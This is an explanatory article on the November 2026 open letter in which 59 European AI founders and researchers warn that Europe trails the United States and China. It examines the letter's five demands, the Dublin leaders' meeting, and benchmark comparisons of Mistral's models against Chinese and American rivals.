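# The November 2026 warning that Europe lags the United States and China in AI

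## What the Financial Times reported and the events around it

On 18 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that more than 50 AI executives and researchers had written to António Costa and Ursula von der Leyen. Costa, as president of the European Council, chairs the meetings of the EU's 27 national leaders, and von der Leyen is president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The signatories warned that Europe would fall further behind the United States and China in developing advanced AI unless it made a greater effort. They also said Europe risked losing its economic competitiveness and its technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to obtain and use essential technology without a foreign state or company being able to cut it off or dictate terms.

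Five days before the Financial Times report, the EU's national leaders had met in Dublin for their first dedicated discussion of AI. Governments were also negotiating the EU's seven-year budget for 2028 to 2034. The report was based on an open letter with 59 signatories, The54's *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026), dated 15 October. The letter predates both the Dublin meeting and the invitation to it, so it could not have been industry's verdict on the meeting.

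### From the letter to the headlines

Readers without a Financial Times subscription know the article through retellings, several of them from Russian state media. The fullest is *FT* (2026) from Prime, a Moscow business news agency. RT, the state broadcaster, put its own *FT* (2026) online in the same minute, and Sputnik's *英媒：歐盟業內人士擔憂在人工智能技術領域落後於美國和中國* (2026) followed in Chinese that evening. The three are not independent sources, since Sputnik's text follows Prime's almost sentence for sentence and their agreement therefore adds little evidence. RT chose its own details and gave the number of signatories as 59.

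The Russian reports can be checked against *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'* (2026), which the European broadcaster Euronews published 48 minutes before Prime's story. In it, technology leaders, among them the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the economist Philippe Aghion, ask the EU to reserve money for AI in its next budget. The Russian texts match the Euronews story on the central point, that people from industry and research gave the warning to EU leaders.

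The headlines are less precise. Prime's first sentence attributes the fear to representatives of the AI industry in the EU, but its headline leaves them out. It uses a verb with no subject, which Russian allows, and translates roughly as "in the EU they fear" that Europe is lagging. RT used the same construction. A reader who sees only the headline can easily conclude that EU institutions or governments had admitted to the fear. Sputnik's Chinese headline mentions the industry insiders, but its opening sentence mistakenly says Europe is behind in the "opening" of advanced AI technology, a word that differs from "development" by one character in Chinese.

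Some of the changes affect what the signatories seem to want. Prime writes that Europe will fall further behind unless it steps up its efforts, while RT writes that it will do so unless it increases investment. Money is a large part of what the signatories ask for, but RT's next paragraphs also list lighter regulation, government purchases of European technology and new research centres. Prime names only Costa and von der Leyen as recipients, but the 54 signatories also addressed the letter to all 27 heads of state and government, who control most of the money.

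The sentence that Prime puts in quotation marks uses "unless" to make its forecast conditional. It refers to "researchers and executives" in the third person, so it is evidently the newspaper's summary rather than the signatories' own wording. Euronews' other editions dropped the condition. The German headline, *Europäische Tech-Gründer und Forscher warnen* (2026), was followed by the statement that the EU is losing touch in AI, and the Spanish one, *59 expertos alertan* (2026), by the statement that Europe is being left behind in the race. These unconditional versions are closer to the original, in which the signatories wrote that "the gap is widening every quarter".

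The EU did not issue this warning, but some of its office-holders have said similar things. In August, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that Europe risked being caricatured as a spectator of AI development that sends its skilled workers abroad and pays a high price for American or Chinese technology (The National, 2026). Von der Leyen backed his warning and urged European businesses to use AI to make up for lost economic power. Agence Europe's *Valdis Dombrovskis warns that EU must "catch up" on artificial intelligence* reports that the commissioner for the economy also conceded that Europe never got the full productivity gains of the internet, and said it must not repeat the mistake.

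In her State of the Union address on 16 September, von der Leyen argued that Europe does not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, called this a major shift from 2025, when the official line was that European AI was essential to the continent's independence. Prime ended its item on the letter with the same position, which differs somewhat from that of the signatories, even though von der Leyen was one of the people they were writing to.

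### The Dublin meeting of 13 November

On 3 November, Costa invited the leaders to the meeting in a letter, *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026* (Costa, 2026). He wrote that the pace of AI development now required "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level". In a post on X, quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026), he listed the aims as competitiveness, "AI sovereignty" and a European contribution to international cooperation on governing AI. According to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026), a steering note for the meeting pointed to Europe's reliance on overseas providers for computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models.

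Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, reported on the morning of the summit that American envoys had flown into Dublin to see President Zelenskyy and that the organisers had added Ukraine to the programme. The leaders agreed on a European team for the peace talks. On AI they produced statements of intent, which is about as much as an informal meeting can produce, since it adopts no formal conclusions.

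Two outsiders briefed the leaders. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, a Paris company and the largest AI developer in Europe, spoke about Europe's position in the global field. Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google researcher who won the Nobel Prize in Physics and whose work underlies much of modern AI, spoke about the risks. Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) listed his topics beforehand as safety, cybersecurity, employment and the wider effects on society. Together the two speakers covered both halves of the agenda. Mensch's company stands to gain if European governments buy European AI, which is some reason to want other evidence for the industrial case he made, though not to dismiss it.

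Costa concluded afterwards that Europe should speed up its adoption of AI, reduce critical dependencies and mobilise public and private money to develop competitive models of its own. Anadolu's *AB yapay zekada teknolojik bağımsızlığın yolunu arıyor*, the most detailed account of the closing press conference, reports that he said catching up with global rivals would take significant extra funding, and that the next long-term budget and the proposed European Competitiveness Fund would be decisive. He also argued that no AI strategy can succeed without public trust, which requires clear oversight.

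Von der Leyen began with Europe's strengths: large industrial companies, a long manufacturing tradition, scientific expertise and plenty of valuable industrial data. She said that an average of 37 percent of EU businesses use AI, and that she wanted to take the technology from the screen into the physical world. She also said that Europe lacked large investments in chips, computing capacity and the most advanced models. The Commission's seven planned AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres, are meant to close part of that gap. She estimated that closing all of it would require at least €500 billion.

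That figure calls for some caution, because the agencies did not agree on what it would buy. Anadolu described it as the investment that her goals for AI require. The Austrian agency APA, in trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), said the money was for things such as computing power and Europe's own top models, and would come from private investors as well as the EU budget. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) attached the same sum to Europe's "broader technological sovereignty ambitions", which cover considerably more. None of the three said how many years the spending would cover. Spending half a trillion euros over three years is very different from spending it over ten, so the estimate cannot yet be used to measure how far behind Europe is.

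After the talks, President Emmanuel Macron of France wrote on X that Europe had everything it needed to stay in the race but no time to lose. He added that if Europe wanted its companies to grow at home, it should give them their first big orders there. He and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that European technology leaders would meet in Paris on 2 December.

The leaders will return to the subject on 5 February 2027, and Costa also wants AI's effect on society to be a central theme of the EU's Social Summit that year. According to Prime, the Commission planned to identify the most promising uses of AI in each economic sector, and the models, chips and computing capacity they would need, by December. It then planned to finish a report and a new strategy in early 2027. At the end of November it received an outside blueprint for closing what NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn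 AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) described as a "widening" gap with the United States and China.

### Who decides what

Neither Costa nor von der Leyen can grant what the signatories ask for. The European Council consists of the heads of state or government of the member states, its own president and the president of the Commission. It sets the Union's political direction, mostly by consensus, and passes no laws. When it votes, the two presidents have no vote. Costa influences the leaders by choosing what they discuss and steering them towards agreement. In early December, The Brussels Times' *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns* (2026) covered a speech in which he named the three main responsibilities of EU leaders: economic strength, security together with enlargement, and steering technological change.

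The Commission proposes EU laws and the long-term budget, manages EU programmes and makes sure that member states and companies follow the rules. A proposal normally becomes law only when both the Council of the European Union and the elected European Parliament approve it. The Council of the European Union is made up of national ministers and is a different body from the European Council. The long-term budget needs Parliament's consent and the agreement of every member state, so a single government can hold up the whole plan.

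Much of what affects AI is outside the EU budget. Member states run their own tax systems, pension rules, universities and energy policies, and their public bodies do most public purchasing. Macron's proposal about first orders, for instance, depends largely on thousands of national and local purchasers, who must follow EU rules on public contracts.

### The basic terms, and what "behind" can mean

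Most of the dispute concerns *compute*, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI models. Training sets a model's parameters, the large set of numbers that determines how it responds to an input. If the developer publishes those numbers, the result is an *open-weight model*, which others can run and adapt on their own machines. This matters for sovereignty because a company that sells access through its own servers can withdraw it, whereas users who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep it, although they still need compute to run it.

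A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model can lose this status without getting worse if a competitor releases a better one, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep spending money.

"Behind" is probably the most confusing word in the debate, because it can mean three things. It can mean a *gap in level*, where one side has less of something than the other on a given date, such as capital, compute or the capability of its best model. The signatories describe this kind of gap when they write that Europe has only "a fraction" of the money, computing power and means of turning young companies into large ones that its rivals can draw on. It can also mean a *widening gap*, which can only be shown with measurements from at least two dates. Finally, it can mean a *delay*, the number of months since the leader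 was where the follower is now.

These measures can move in different directions. In an invented example, Europe's compute rises from 10 units to 20 while a rival's rises from 100 to 180. The absolute gap widens from 90 units to 160, but Europe's compute grows from 10 to about 11 percent of the rival's. If the rival instead doubles its capacity every year and Europe follows the same path one year later, Europe stays one year behind with half as much capacity, but the absolute gap doubles every year.

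Measuring Europe's lag as a length of time works well for AI models, because one can look up when the leader first reached a given score. It works less well for venture capital, where nobody expects Europe to follow the American path a year or two later. The letter concerns the EU, but many comparisons of "Europe" include Britain, which can change the result considerably.

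## The open letter and its argument

The54, the group behind the letter, is named after the idea of a joint appeal by 27 entrepreneurs and 27 AI scientists, matching the EU's 27 member states. Its website emphasizes that the scientists who produce the basic knowledge and the entrepreneurs who build companies on it want the same things from the EU.

In the end 59 people signed. *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026) counts 30 entrepreneurs and 29 scientists, with every member state represented. The name has misled some readers, and the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *„Lista 54”. Czołowi naukowcy i przedsiębiorcy wzywają Brukselę do inwestycji w AI* (2026) reported exactly 27 of each. The business signatories include the chief executives of ElevenLabs (synthetic voices), Lovable (software generated from a description) and DeepL (machine translation), along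 with Octave Klaba of the French cloud company OVHcloud and Rafał Brzoska of the Polish parcel-locker company InPost. The scientists include LeCun, Aghion and the machine-learning researchers Bernhard Schölkopf, Sepp Hochreiter and Max Welling.

The initiative started in Poland. Rzeczpospolita names Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw and director of the IDEAS Research Institute, as its initiator. Sankowski told Kostanic that he was one of a core group and that The54 currently has no single leader or spokesperson. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) reports that the organisers personally invited each signatory for their record in building European technology companies or in AI research, and have closed the list to new names. The total of 59 signatories therefore doesn't measure how widely European founders and researchers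 share these views.

Nearly five weeks passed between the date on the letter and its release to the press. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn*, says the signatories' press office sent the text to her publication. The group probably finished the letter in October and held it back until it would get more attention. Rzeczpospolita connected the release with an extraordinary summit on the long-term budget planned for 26 and 27 November, which Sankowski called the real test of European leaders' declarations about AI.

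### The five demands

The first demand is for simpler rules. The signatories welcome the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package that simplified EU digital law, and want the current review of all EU digital rules to end in binding cuts. They also want a "28th regime", an optional set of company rules that a firm could use across the EU instead of the national law of one of the 27 member states. They want every member state to treat employee stock options the same way. These options let staff buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, and young companies often use them to attract people whose market salary they can't afford. The signatories accept that the EU must protect safety and fundamental rights, and this part of the letter doesn't name any provision to repeal.

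Their second demand concerns scale-ups, young companies past their first product that need large sums to grow. The signatories write that too many Europeans start their companies in the United States or move there in later funding rounds. They want pension funds and insurers to put some of Europe's savings into funds that finance scale-ups. They also want governments to act as anchor customers, large early buyers whose orders make a new supplier viable. Their other requests here are a single market for capital, more flexible licensing of intellectual property, access to compute, investment in open datasets, and legal certainty about the reuse of publicly available data.

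The third demand made the headlines. The signatories want both the European Competitiveness Fund and the EU's next research programme to set aside money that can only be spent on AI. They name no amount, but say it should be "visible from Washington and Beijing" and attract a multiple of itself in private investment. Until the new budget starts, they want the EU to direct its existing IT spending towards European AI providers.

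The fourth demand is that the EU and its member states jointly fund elite research institutions devoted entirely to AI. These would be independent, run on scientific merit and required to work closely with European technology companies. The signatories cite as a model the ELLIS Institutes, which grew out of a European network of machine-learning researchers.

The fifth demand begins by complaining that Europe has settled for regulating what others invent. The signatories want a standing competitiveness agenda for AI, with published targets for investment, compute, talent and adoption (use by firms, public bodies and people). The Commission and the European Council would adopt the targets, and heads of government would review progress every year. This would cost almost nothing and might be the most useful of the five demands, since the EU announces many technology programmes and a yearly review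 would make it harder to forget the ones that fail. But the call for measurable targets fits poorly with the third demand, which asks for a sum that nobody can measure, so any government could claim to have provided it.

At least one signatory, Aghion, has been more specific elsewhere. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, describes a strategy that Aghion published in September with Margrethe Vestager, the former EU competition commissioner, and others. Their target, which can be checked in 2030, is for Europe to have 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by then.

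### The argument in five premises

The signatories don't lay out their reasoning step by step, but it comes to something like this:

1. Europe is behind the United States and China in AI, and the gap is widening.
2. If this continues, Europe will lose its technological sovereignty and its economic competitiveness.
3. The causes are ones that EU policy can change.
4. Public money on a large scale would draw in a larger amount of private money.
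5. Whatever the 2028–2034 budget leaves out will not exist before 2035.

The letter concludes that EU leaders should adopt the five priorities now and, above all, reserve a large sum for AI while they are still negotiating the budget.

To support the first premise, the signatories write that the EU has allocated tens of billions of euros to AI gigafactories, while American companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure this year alone. The difference in scale is informative, but the EU figure covers a public programme that runs over several years, while the American figure is a single year of corporate spending. A like-for-like comparison would compare European and American companies' spending. The signatories' comparison also leaves out China, and because it covers a single point in time, it can't show that the gap is widening.

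The signatories assert the second premise without explaining how the damage would occur. The premise combines lost competitiveness with dependence on foreign suppliers, but either can happen without the other. A country could buy all its AI from abroad, use it very well and become richer, while remaining exposed to a supplier that raises prices or cuts it off. It could also build its own models at great expense and get little growth from them. Moving from "behind in AI" to "uncompetitive" requires assuming that making advanced AI matters more for an economy than using it. This seems to be one of the main points on which the signatories and von der Leyen differ.

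The third premise has some support, mostly from experience. The signatories report that founders leave for the United States and that Europe's researchers often do their best work for foreign companies. They don't say how many people do so, how the numbers have changed, or how much of the movement they would expect to stop if the rules were the same everywhere. National governments also largely control some of what the signatories want changed, including the treatment of stock options and pension savings. The signatories don't mention energy in their first four demands. By contrast, specialists consulted by the Commission's AI Office put computing infrastructure and the power to run it at the top of the list for the next two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings EU competitiveness sovereignty and security*.

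The case for the money depends on the fourth premise, but the signatories offer neither a precedent nor an estimate of the multiple they expect. Such multiples are easy to overstate. If the EU put €10 billion into AI companies and private investors added €30 billion, the reported multiple would be three. But if the investors would have spent €20 billion anyway, the public money attracted only €10 billion, and the true multiple is one. Finding the true multiple requires an estimate of what investors would have spent without the programme, and official reports on investment schemes often don't estimate this convincingly.

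The American comparison raises a further difficulty, because most of those hundreds of billions came from companies that expected a return and needed no government allocation to attract them. The specialists whom the AI Office consulted stressed that private investment drives frontier AI worldwide, and that Europe should first remove the barriers that make it unattractive to investors. Some of them recommended selective public investments as a complement. The signatories also want both fewer barriers and public investment, but their most urgent demand is for the public money.

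Read literally, the fifth premise is false, because EU leaders can revise a budget while it is running, and national governments and private investors can spend at any time. The signatories' own example is evidence against it, since the Commission announced the AI gigafactories in February 2025, four years into a seven-year budget. But new programmes are much easier to create at the start of a budget than in the middle, and the next long-term budget ends in 2034. It is therefore reasonable to make the weaker claim that AI will probably get less EU money before 2035 if it has no reserved place in that budget.

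Even that version applies to only part of the letter. The EU could create a 28th regime, or leaders could start reviewing AI targets every year, without waiting for the budget. The deadline matters mainly for the dedicated allocation and the EU's share of the new institutions. Doubts about the fourth and fifth premises therefore weaken the case for this funding but don't affect most of the first, second and fifth demands. The third premise matters more, because if EU policy can't change the causes of the lag, none of the five demands would do much good.

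### What the signatories stand to gain

Several signatories run companies that would benefit directly, most clearly from the demand that the EU spend its existing IT budgets on European AI providers. An administration with 24 official languages is an obvious customer for the language software that DeepL and ElevenLabs sell, and OVHcloud rents out computing capacity. Taxpayers would pay for this, and some public bodies might have to accept a worse or more expensive product because it was European. Pension savers would carry some of the risk of the second demand, since investments in young companies can earn high returns but can also be lost entirely.

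The scientists who make up half the signatories also have interests at stake, though their presence does show that the letter is more than a trade association's list of requests. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, an AI company, and Welling founded CuspAI, which uses AI to look for new materials. Schölkopf leads the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, and the letter presents the ELLIS Institutes as the model for generous new funding. Sankowski also directs a research institute.

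A better reply is that the signatories know the obstacles at first hand. Someone who has tried to raise €200 million in Europe has learned things about European investors that don't appear in official statistics. Some of the demands would also help future competitors at least as much as the signatories. A company that operates in 20 countries has already paid for the legal work, and a 28th regime would spare the next company that expense. Established firms that care only about themselves don't usually ask governments to help newcomers.

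The AI Office's specialists also provide some outside support. Their list, which overlaps heavily with the signatories' list, included computing, energy, growth capital, legal certainty about training data, and the difficulty of attracting and keeping talented people.

First-hand knowledge also has limits here, because the organisers chose business signatories for their success in building European companies. An invitation list like this one tends to leave out founders whose companies failed, or who left for California and stayed there, and those founders could best say which obstacle was decisive. On the whole, it seems right to take the signatories seriously on what gets in the way of a growing AI company, but to want independent evidence on how much public money would help and who should receive it.

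### Earlier appeals

European business leaders have been writing open letters about AI for several years, and their demands have changed considerably. In June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies such as Renault, Heineken and Siemens protested against the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. They warned about competitiveness and technological sovereignty, but they mainly wanted the EU to do less. They objected to strict duties for makers of general-purpose models and preferred a law of broad principles, with an expert body to work out the details. The final law of 2024 kept binding duties for such models and reserved the heaviest for the most powerful ones, and the Commission set up the AI Office to supervise them. This was at most a partial success for the executives, and their contribution is hard to judge because the French, German and Italian governments had pressed for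 lighter rules in the same months.

MediaPost's *Criteo, Ericsson, Meta, Others Sign Open Letter To EU On AI Regulation* reports that Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, coordinated the September 2024 letter, which ran as an advertisement in the Financial Times with the backing of Ericsson, SAP, Spotify and dozens of other companies. They wanted regulators to decide quickly and consistently whether developers could train AI on Europeans' data. Meta had a pressing reason to ask because it had paused its own plans to do so that summer at the request of the Irish data protection authority. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities set out conditions under which such training could be lawful, and in May 2025 Meta began to train on its European users' public posts.

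LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed the 2024 letter. Its signatories also warned that Europe risked falling further behind, but they blamed inconsistent decisions by regulators. The 2026 letter puts the shortage of capital, compute and scaling capacity first. Both diagnoses could be correct, but the cause each group put first matches what its organisers needed. A wealthy American platform wanted permission to use data, while European founders and scientists want funding and customers.

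By 2025 the emphasis had moved from restraint to building and buying. EuroStack, a movement for a European digital supply chain, published its open letter in March of that year. EuroStack's *European Industry Calls for Strong Commitment to Sovereign Digital Infrastructure* presents the aim as connecting Europe's existing digital assets, coordinating public and private investment in them and getting people to use them. It also warns against treating AI as the only way to close the competitiveness gap. The54's demands include no such warning. EuroStack's supporters wanted public bodies to buy European and wanted a fund for sovereign infrastructure. The idea of a fund did not originate with them, since von der Leyen had promised a competitiveness fund in July 2024. Buying European has since become a fairly ordinary recommendation for a national leader to make, and Macron made it after the Dublin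 meeting.

Two further appeals in 2025 anticipated parts of The54's letter. One, the Initiative for Science in Europe's *Open letter of scientists and entrepreneurs regarding MFF and FP10*, asked for a substantial, protected research budget that would not be absorbed into the Competitiveness Fund. That July the Commission proposed a separate research programme, though one closely linked to the Fund. The54 also want protected money, but only for AI and within both programmes. If the total budget is fixed, reserving money for AI leaves less for other researchers, such as the plant scientists who signed the Initiative's letter.

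In September 2025, 39 chief executives called for less red tape and a strong public-private partnership. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), the trade association that published the call, added that industry leaders were ready to co-invest. This is about the closest any of these appeals comes to supporting the fourth premise, though readiness to invest is not a commitment of money. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus about ten weeks later, but it had been planning to simplify digital law since the beginning of the year.

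### After the release

The quickest political response came from Poland. Rzeczpospolita's *Tusk chce zorganizować europejski szczyt AI w Polsce. Wskazał kluczowe cele* (2026) reported on 19 November that the prime minister, Donald Tusk, had answered the letter by announcing a high-level AI summit in Warsaw in early 2027. He wants the summit to prepare two joint projects. The first, an "EMBL for AI", is named after the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which more than two dozen countries fund together. It would bring researchers, compute and capital into one centre to develop European models, a plan close to the signatories' fourth demand. The second, an "Airbus for AI", would be a European consortium for AI in industry and in machines that act in the physical world.

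Warsaw Business Journal's *Tusk issues statement proposing unification of Europe on AI race* (2026) shows that Tusk was already calling for closer European cooperation on 14 November, four days before the letter's release. The letter probably gave him an occasion for something he wanted to do anyway. The French presidency's site lists EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research on sovereign AI, among the announcements of 2 December, beside Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). EFAI resembles the letter's fourth demand but may not be a response to it, because governments and companies rarely put together a joint research programme in two weeks.

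The54 also plan to publish an AI index, which they hope to use to hold governments to account. It would let them track Europe's progress themselves, which is part of their fifth demand, even if leaders don't agree to a yearly review. If they combine investment, compute, talent and adoption into a single score, the result will depend on how they weight each measure. A heavy weight on public investment, which the signatories are asking for, would make Europe look worse. Separate figures for each measure, published with the underlying data, would be easier to trust.

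The index could also cover fragmentation, which more money alone would not solve. In his interview with Kostanic, Sankowski complained about national silos and duplicated research networks. According to the headline, Europe has 35 national language models, none of them competitive. If that is right, European governments already fund a good deal of AI development, and a larger budget divided the same way could produce more uncompetitive national models.

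## Research, talent and frontier models

Comparing AI models tests fairly directly the letter's first premise, that Europe is behind and the gap is widening. Developers release models on known dates, independent companies run the same tests on all of them, and Europe has one obvious developer to compare, Mistral.

Mistral released a preview of its latest flagship model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights (the trained parameters) on 29 October. According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), the model has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This keeps running costs down. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres, with data in more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc,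 2026) treated it mainly as a rival to Chinese open-weight models, a sensible comparison because the strongest American models are closed.

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, and Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the company also calls it the best open model built in the West. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests on AI models, found that the Large 4 preview was the best model from outside the United States and China. But Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that it scored below open-weight models from four Chinese companies (Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek) in those tests.

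Commentators have described this position differently. In the French trade press, LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) described Large 4 as close to the big Chinese models but unable to rival those of Anthropic and OpenAI. In the Chinese press, 陈's *欧盟首次就AI竞争力开会* (2026) reported a clear gap between Mistral's models and China's best open ones. Maier called the position "mid-pack". The difference between the French and Chinese assessments probably reflects, in part, where they were published.

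The released version of Mistral's Large 4 scores 26 on the current edition of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. The index combines nine tests in areas such as office work, software engineering, physics and factual knowledge. Mistral's Medium 3.5, released in April, scores 5. That is slightly above the median of 4 for comparable open-weight models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Medium 3.5の知能、性能、料金の分析*, so the current tests are very hard for models of that class. Large 4's much larger size explains part of the difference in scores.

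Scores from different editions of the index aren't comparable. Downing gave the preview's score as 38 in early October, and Artificial Analysis now gives the same preview 25, almost certainly because it has since moved to harder tests. Anyone who compared the old 38 with the new 26 would wrongly conclude that Mistral's model had become much worse in three weeks.

### How many months behind?

A delay in months is the time between the first rival model to reach a given score and the European model that matched it. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single score, gives 129 to the model Mistral released on 18 November 2024. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)* also lists an open-weight model with the same score, which the Chinese company Alibaba released on 19 September 2024. Mistral was therefore 60 days, or about two months, behind Alibaba. It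 could have been further behind China as a whole if another Chinese model reached 129 earlier.

The American lead should be measured from the first American model to reach 129, the score of Mistral's model. That first model may be much older than the American model released closest to Mistral's, an OpenAI model that came out two days later and also scored 129. Comparing only those two could make Europe look level with the United States, even though ten models already ranked above Mistral's on the day of its release.

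Four Chinese companies already had better open-weight models when the preview of Mistral's Large 4 appeared, but it is hard to measure how many months behind Large 4 was. Converting its score of 26 into months requires the release dates of the first American and Chinese models to reach 26 on the same edition of the index. Testing companies don't rerun every old model when they change their tests, and Artificial Analysis has no current score even for Mistral's Large 3. The press has reported a figure of one year, but it comes from a dissatisfied customer and describes Mistral's earlier models.

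The signatories also claim that the gap widens every quarter. The two snapshots give this some support in China's case. In late 2024 Mistral's best open model was level with a two-month-old Chinese one, and in October 2026 it trailed the models of four Chinese companies. But the snapshots come from different indexes, and Mistral's best score on the current tests rose by 21 points between April and the end of October. The gap in scores shrank over that period unless the leaders gained at least as much, which is possible.

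Measuring the delay in months between released models probably understates the American lead, because developers test new models internally before selling them and some hold back their strongest ones.

It also leaves out price, which is hard to compare from per-token rates alone. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, and $1.50 and $7.50 for Medium 3.5. Yet Artificial Analysis found that an average task in its index costs $2.06 with Large 4 and $1.04 with Medium 3.5, because Large 4, the newer model, uses many more tokens per task. LeMagIT named running cost as the preview's biggest flaw. Mistral has since cut the cost per task from $4.21 in the preview to $2.06 in the released version, and the time from about 25 minutes to 15.

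None of the nine tests measures how well a model writes Estonian or Maltese, or how well it generates voices or images. A model can therefore lag by many months on the index and still be the best choice for some European customers.

### Counting notable models

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 2 from Europe. France and the United Kingdom produced one each, so the EU apparently had only one. South Korea, with about a ninth of the EU's population, had five.

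Stanford HAI takes these figures from Epoch AI, whose staff select the models by hand. A model can qualify if it advanced the state of the art, is historically significant or is heavily cited. It is counted for a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there, so some models count for more than one country.

The method has weaknesses. It favours developers that release models often, and OpenAI (19 models) and Google (12) together have more entries than all of China. Citations favour developers whom researchers already follow. Mistral released several models in 2025, but France has only one entry because the method selects models judged important rather than counting every release.

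The count is also a poor measure of performance. China had three notable models for every five American ones in 2025, but Stanford HAI put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The count is a poor measure of progress too, because it fell in every major region in 2025 even though models improved a lot that year. Still, no reasonable change to the criteria would reverse a ratio of 50 to 2.

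### Why Ecosia left Mistral

In October 2026 Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that presents itself as green and European, replaced Mistral with open-weight models that include the Chinese Qwen, GLM and Kimi, according to TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026). Ecosia had switched from OpenAI to Mistral only in May. It gets the open-weight models through Melious, a European AI platform.

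*德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型* (杨, 2026) recounts a Politico interview in which Ecosia's founder and chief executive, Christian Kroll, explained the decision. Kroll was disappointed with Mistral's quality and said its model was now a full year behind the competition. He complained of repeated technical problems such as overloaded servers. He said the new arrangement had halved Ecosia's costs and improved performance.

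Kroll also had reasons unrelated to quality. He disliked the large share of nuclear power in French electricity, a complaint that Cadot (2026), in *L'Allemand Ecosia lâche Mistral et ose évoquer l'énergie nucléaire française*, considered audacious given Germany's own energy mix. Kroll also argued that Mistral isn't truly sovereign because it depends on international investors. Foreign investors do play a large part, since Samsung led the €3 billion funding round that Euractiv's *Das französische KI-Unternehmen Mistral wird nach Finanzierungsrunde mit 21 Milliarden Euro bewertet* reported in September.

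These accounts give only Ecosia's side and don't specify which Mistral models it used. In the spring, according to Ecosia, the AI summaries above its search results ran on Mistral Small 3.2, a small model from June 2025. If the rest of the service used models of a similar age, Kroll's "full year" may reflect the age of the product as much as the state of Mistral's research. The complaint is unlikely to be about Large 4, because the preview had been out for only two days when the story broke. The cost saving is harder to discount, since a customer who gets better answers for half the money has a good reason to switch.

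Other customers have moved in the opposite direction. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced a partnership with Mistral on 16 September, citing the need for competition and choice. This shows that some buyers value having a European supplier, though it isn't evidence of quality either. Mistral seems to recognise the demand for Chinese models, since its platform offers Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis.

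### The 35 national models

According to the headline of Sankowski's interview with Kostanic, Europe has 35 national language models and none of them is competitive. The number is plausible for the EU's 27 countries, some of which have more than one project. Spain has ALIA, Poland PLLuM, Bulgaria BgGPT and the Netherlands GPT-NL. But any total depends on whether one counts successive versions separately, includes university and private projects, or adds countries outside the EU.

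On a general index, the second claim is very probably true. If Medium 3.5, from Europe's largest AI developer, scores 5 on the current tests, a national project with a fraction of that developer's budget is unlikely to do better. But most of these projects had other goals. Their sponsors wanted models that handle a smaller language well, or that public bodies can inspect and run themselves, and they wanted local researchers to learn how to build them. A fairer test is whether a national model beats the best foreign open-weight model at tasks in the national language. That test is getting harder to pass now that a single model like Large 4 covers all the EU's official languages, although it may not write all of them well.

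Sankowski's complaint about duplication is stronger than the headline. Two teams that separately clean the same kinds of data and solve the same engineering problems waste some of their money. Merging the projects would save money and might produce a better model for Europe's smaller languages, but it would not by itself put Europe at the frontier. If each of the 35 projects had 100 processors, together they would have 3,500, which is fewer than Mistral used to train one model that ended up behind its Chinese rivals.

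### Where Europe is strong

Europe does much better in research. At the Brussels Economic Forum in May, Dombrovskis said that researchers in the EU produce 22 percent of the world's AI research papers, compared with 17 percent for the United States, according to Jegelevicius (2026), in *Brussels Economic Forum 2026*. Stanford HAI has different figures but also puts Europe ahead of the United States. Its data show how Europe's position changes between research and finished products:

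| Stanford HAI's measure | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Citations of AI publications, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| More visible open-source AI projects, 2025 | 31.7% | 11.0% | 24.5% |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | 3.0% |
| Citations of AI patents, 2010–2024 | 51.9% | 29.8% | 4.2% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 |

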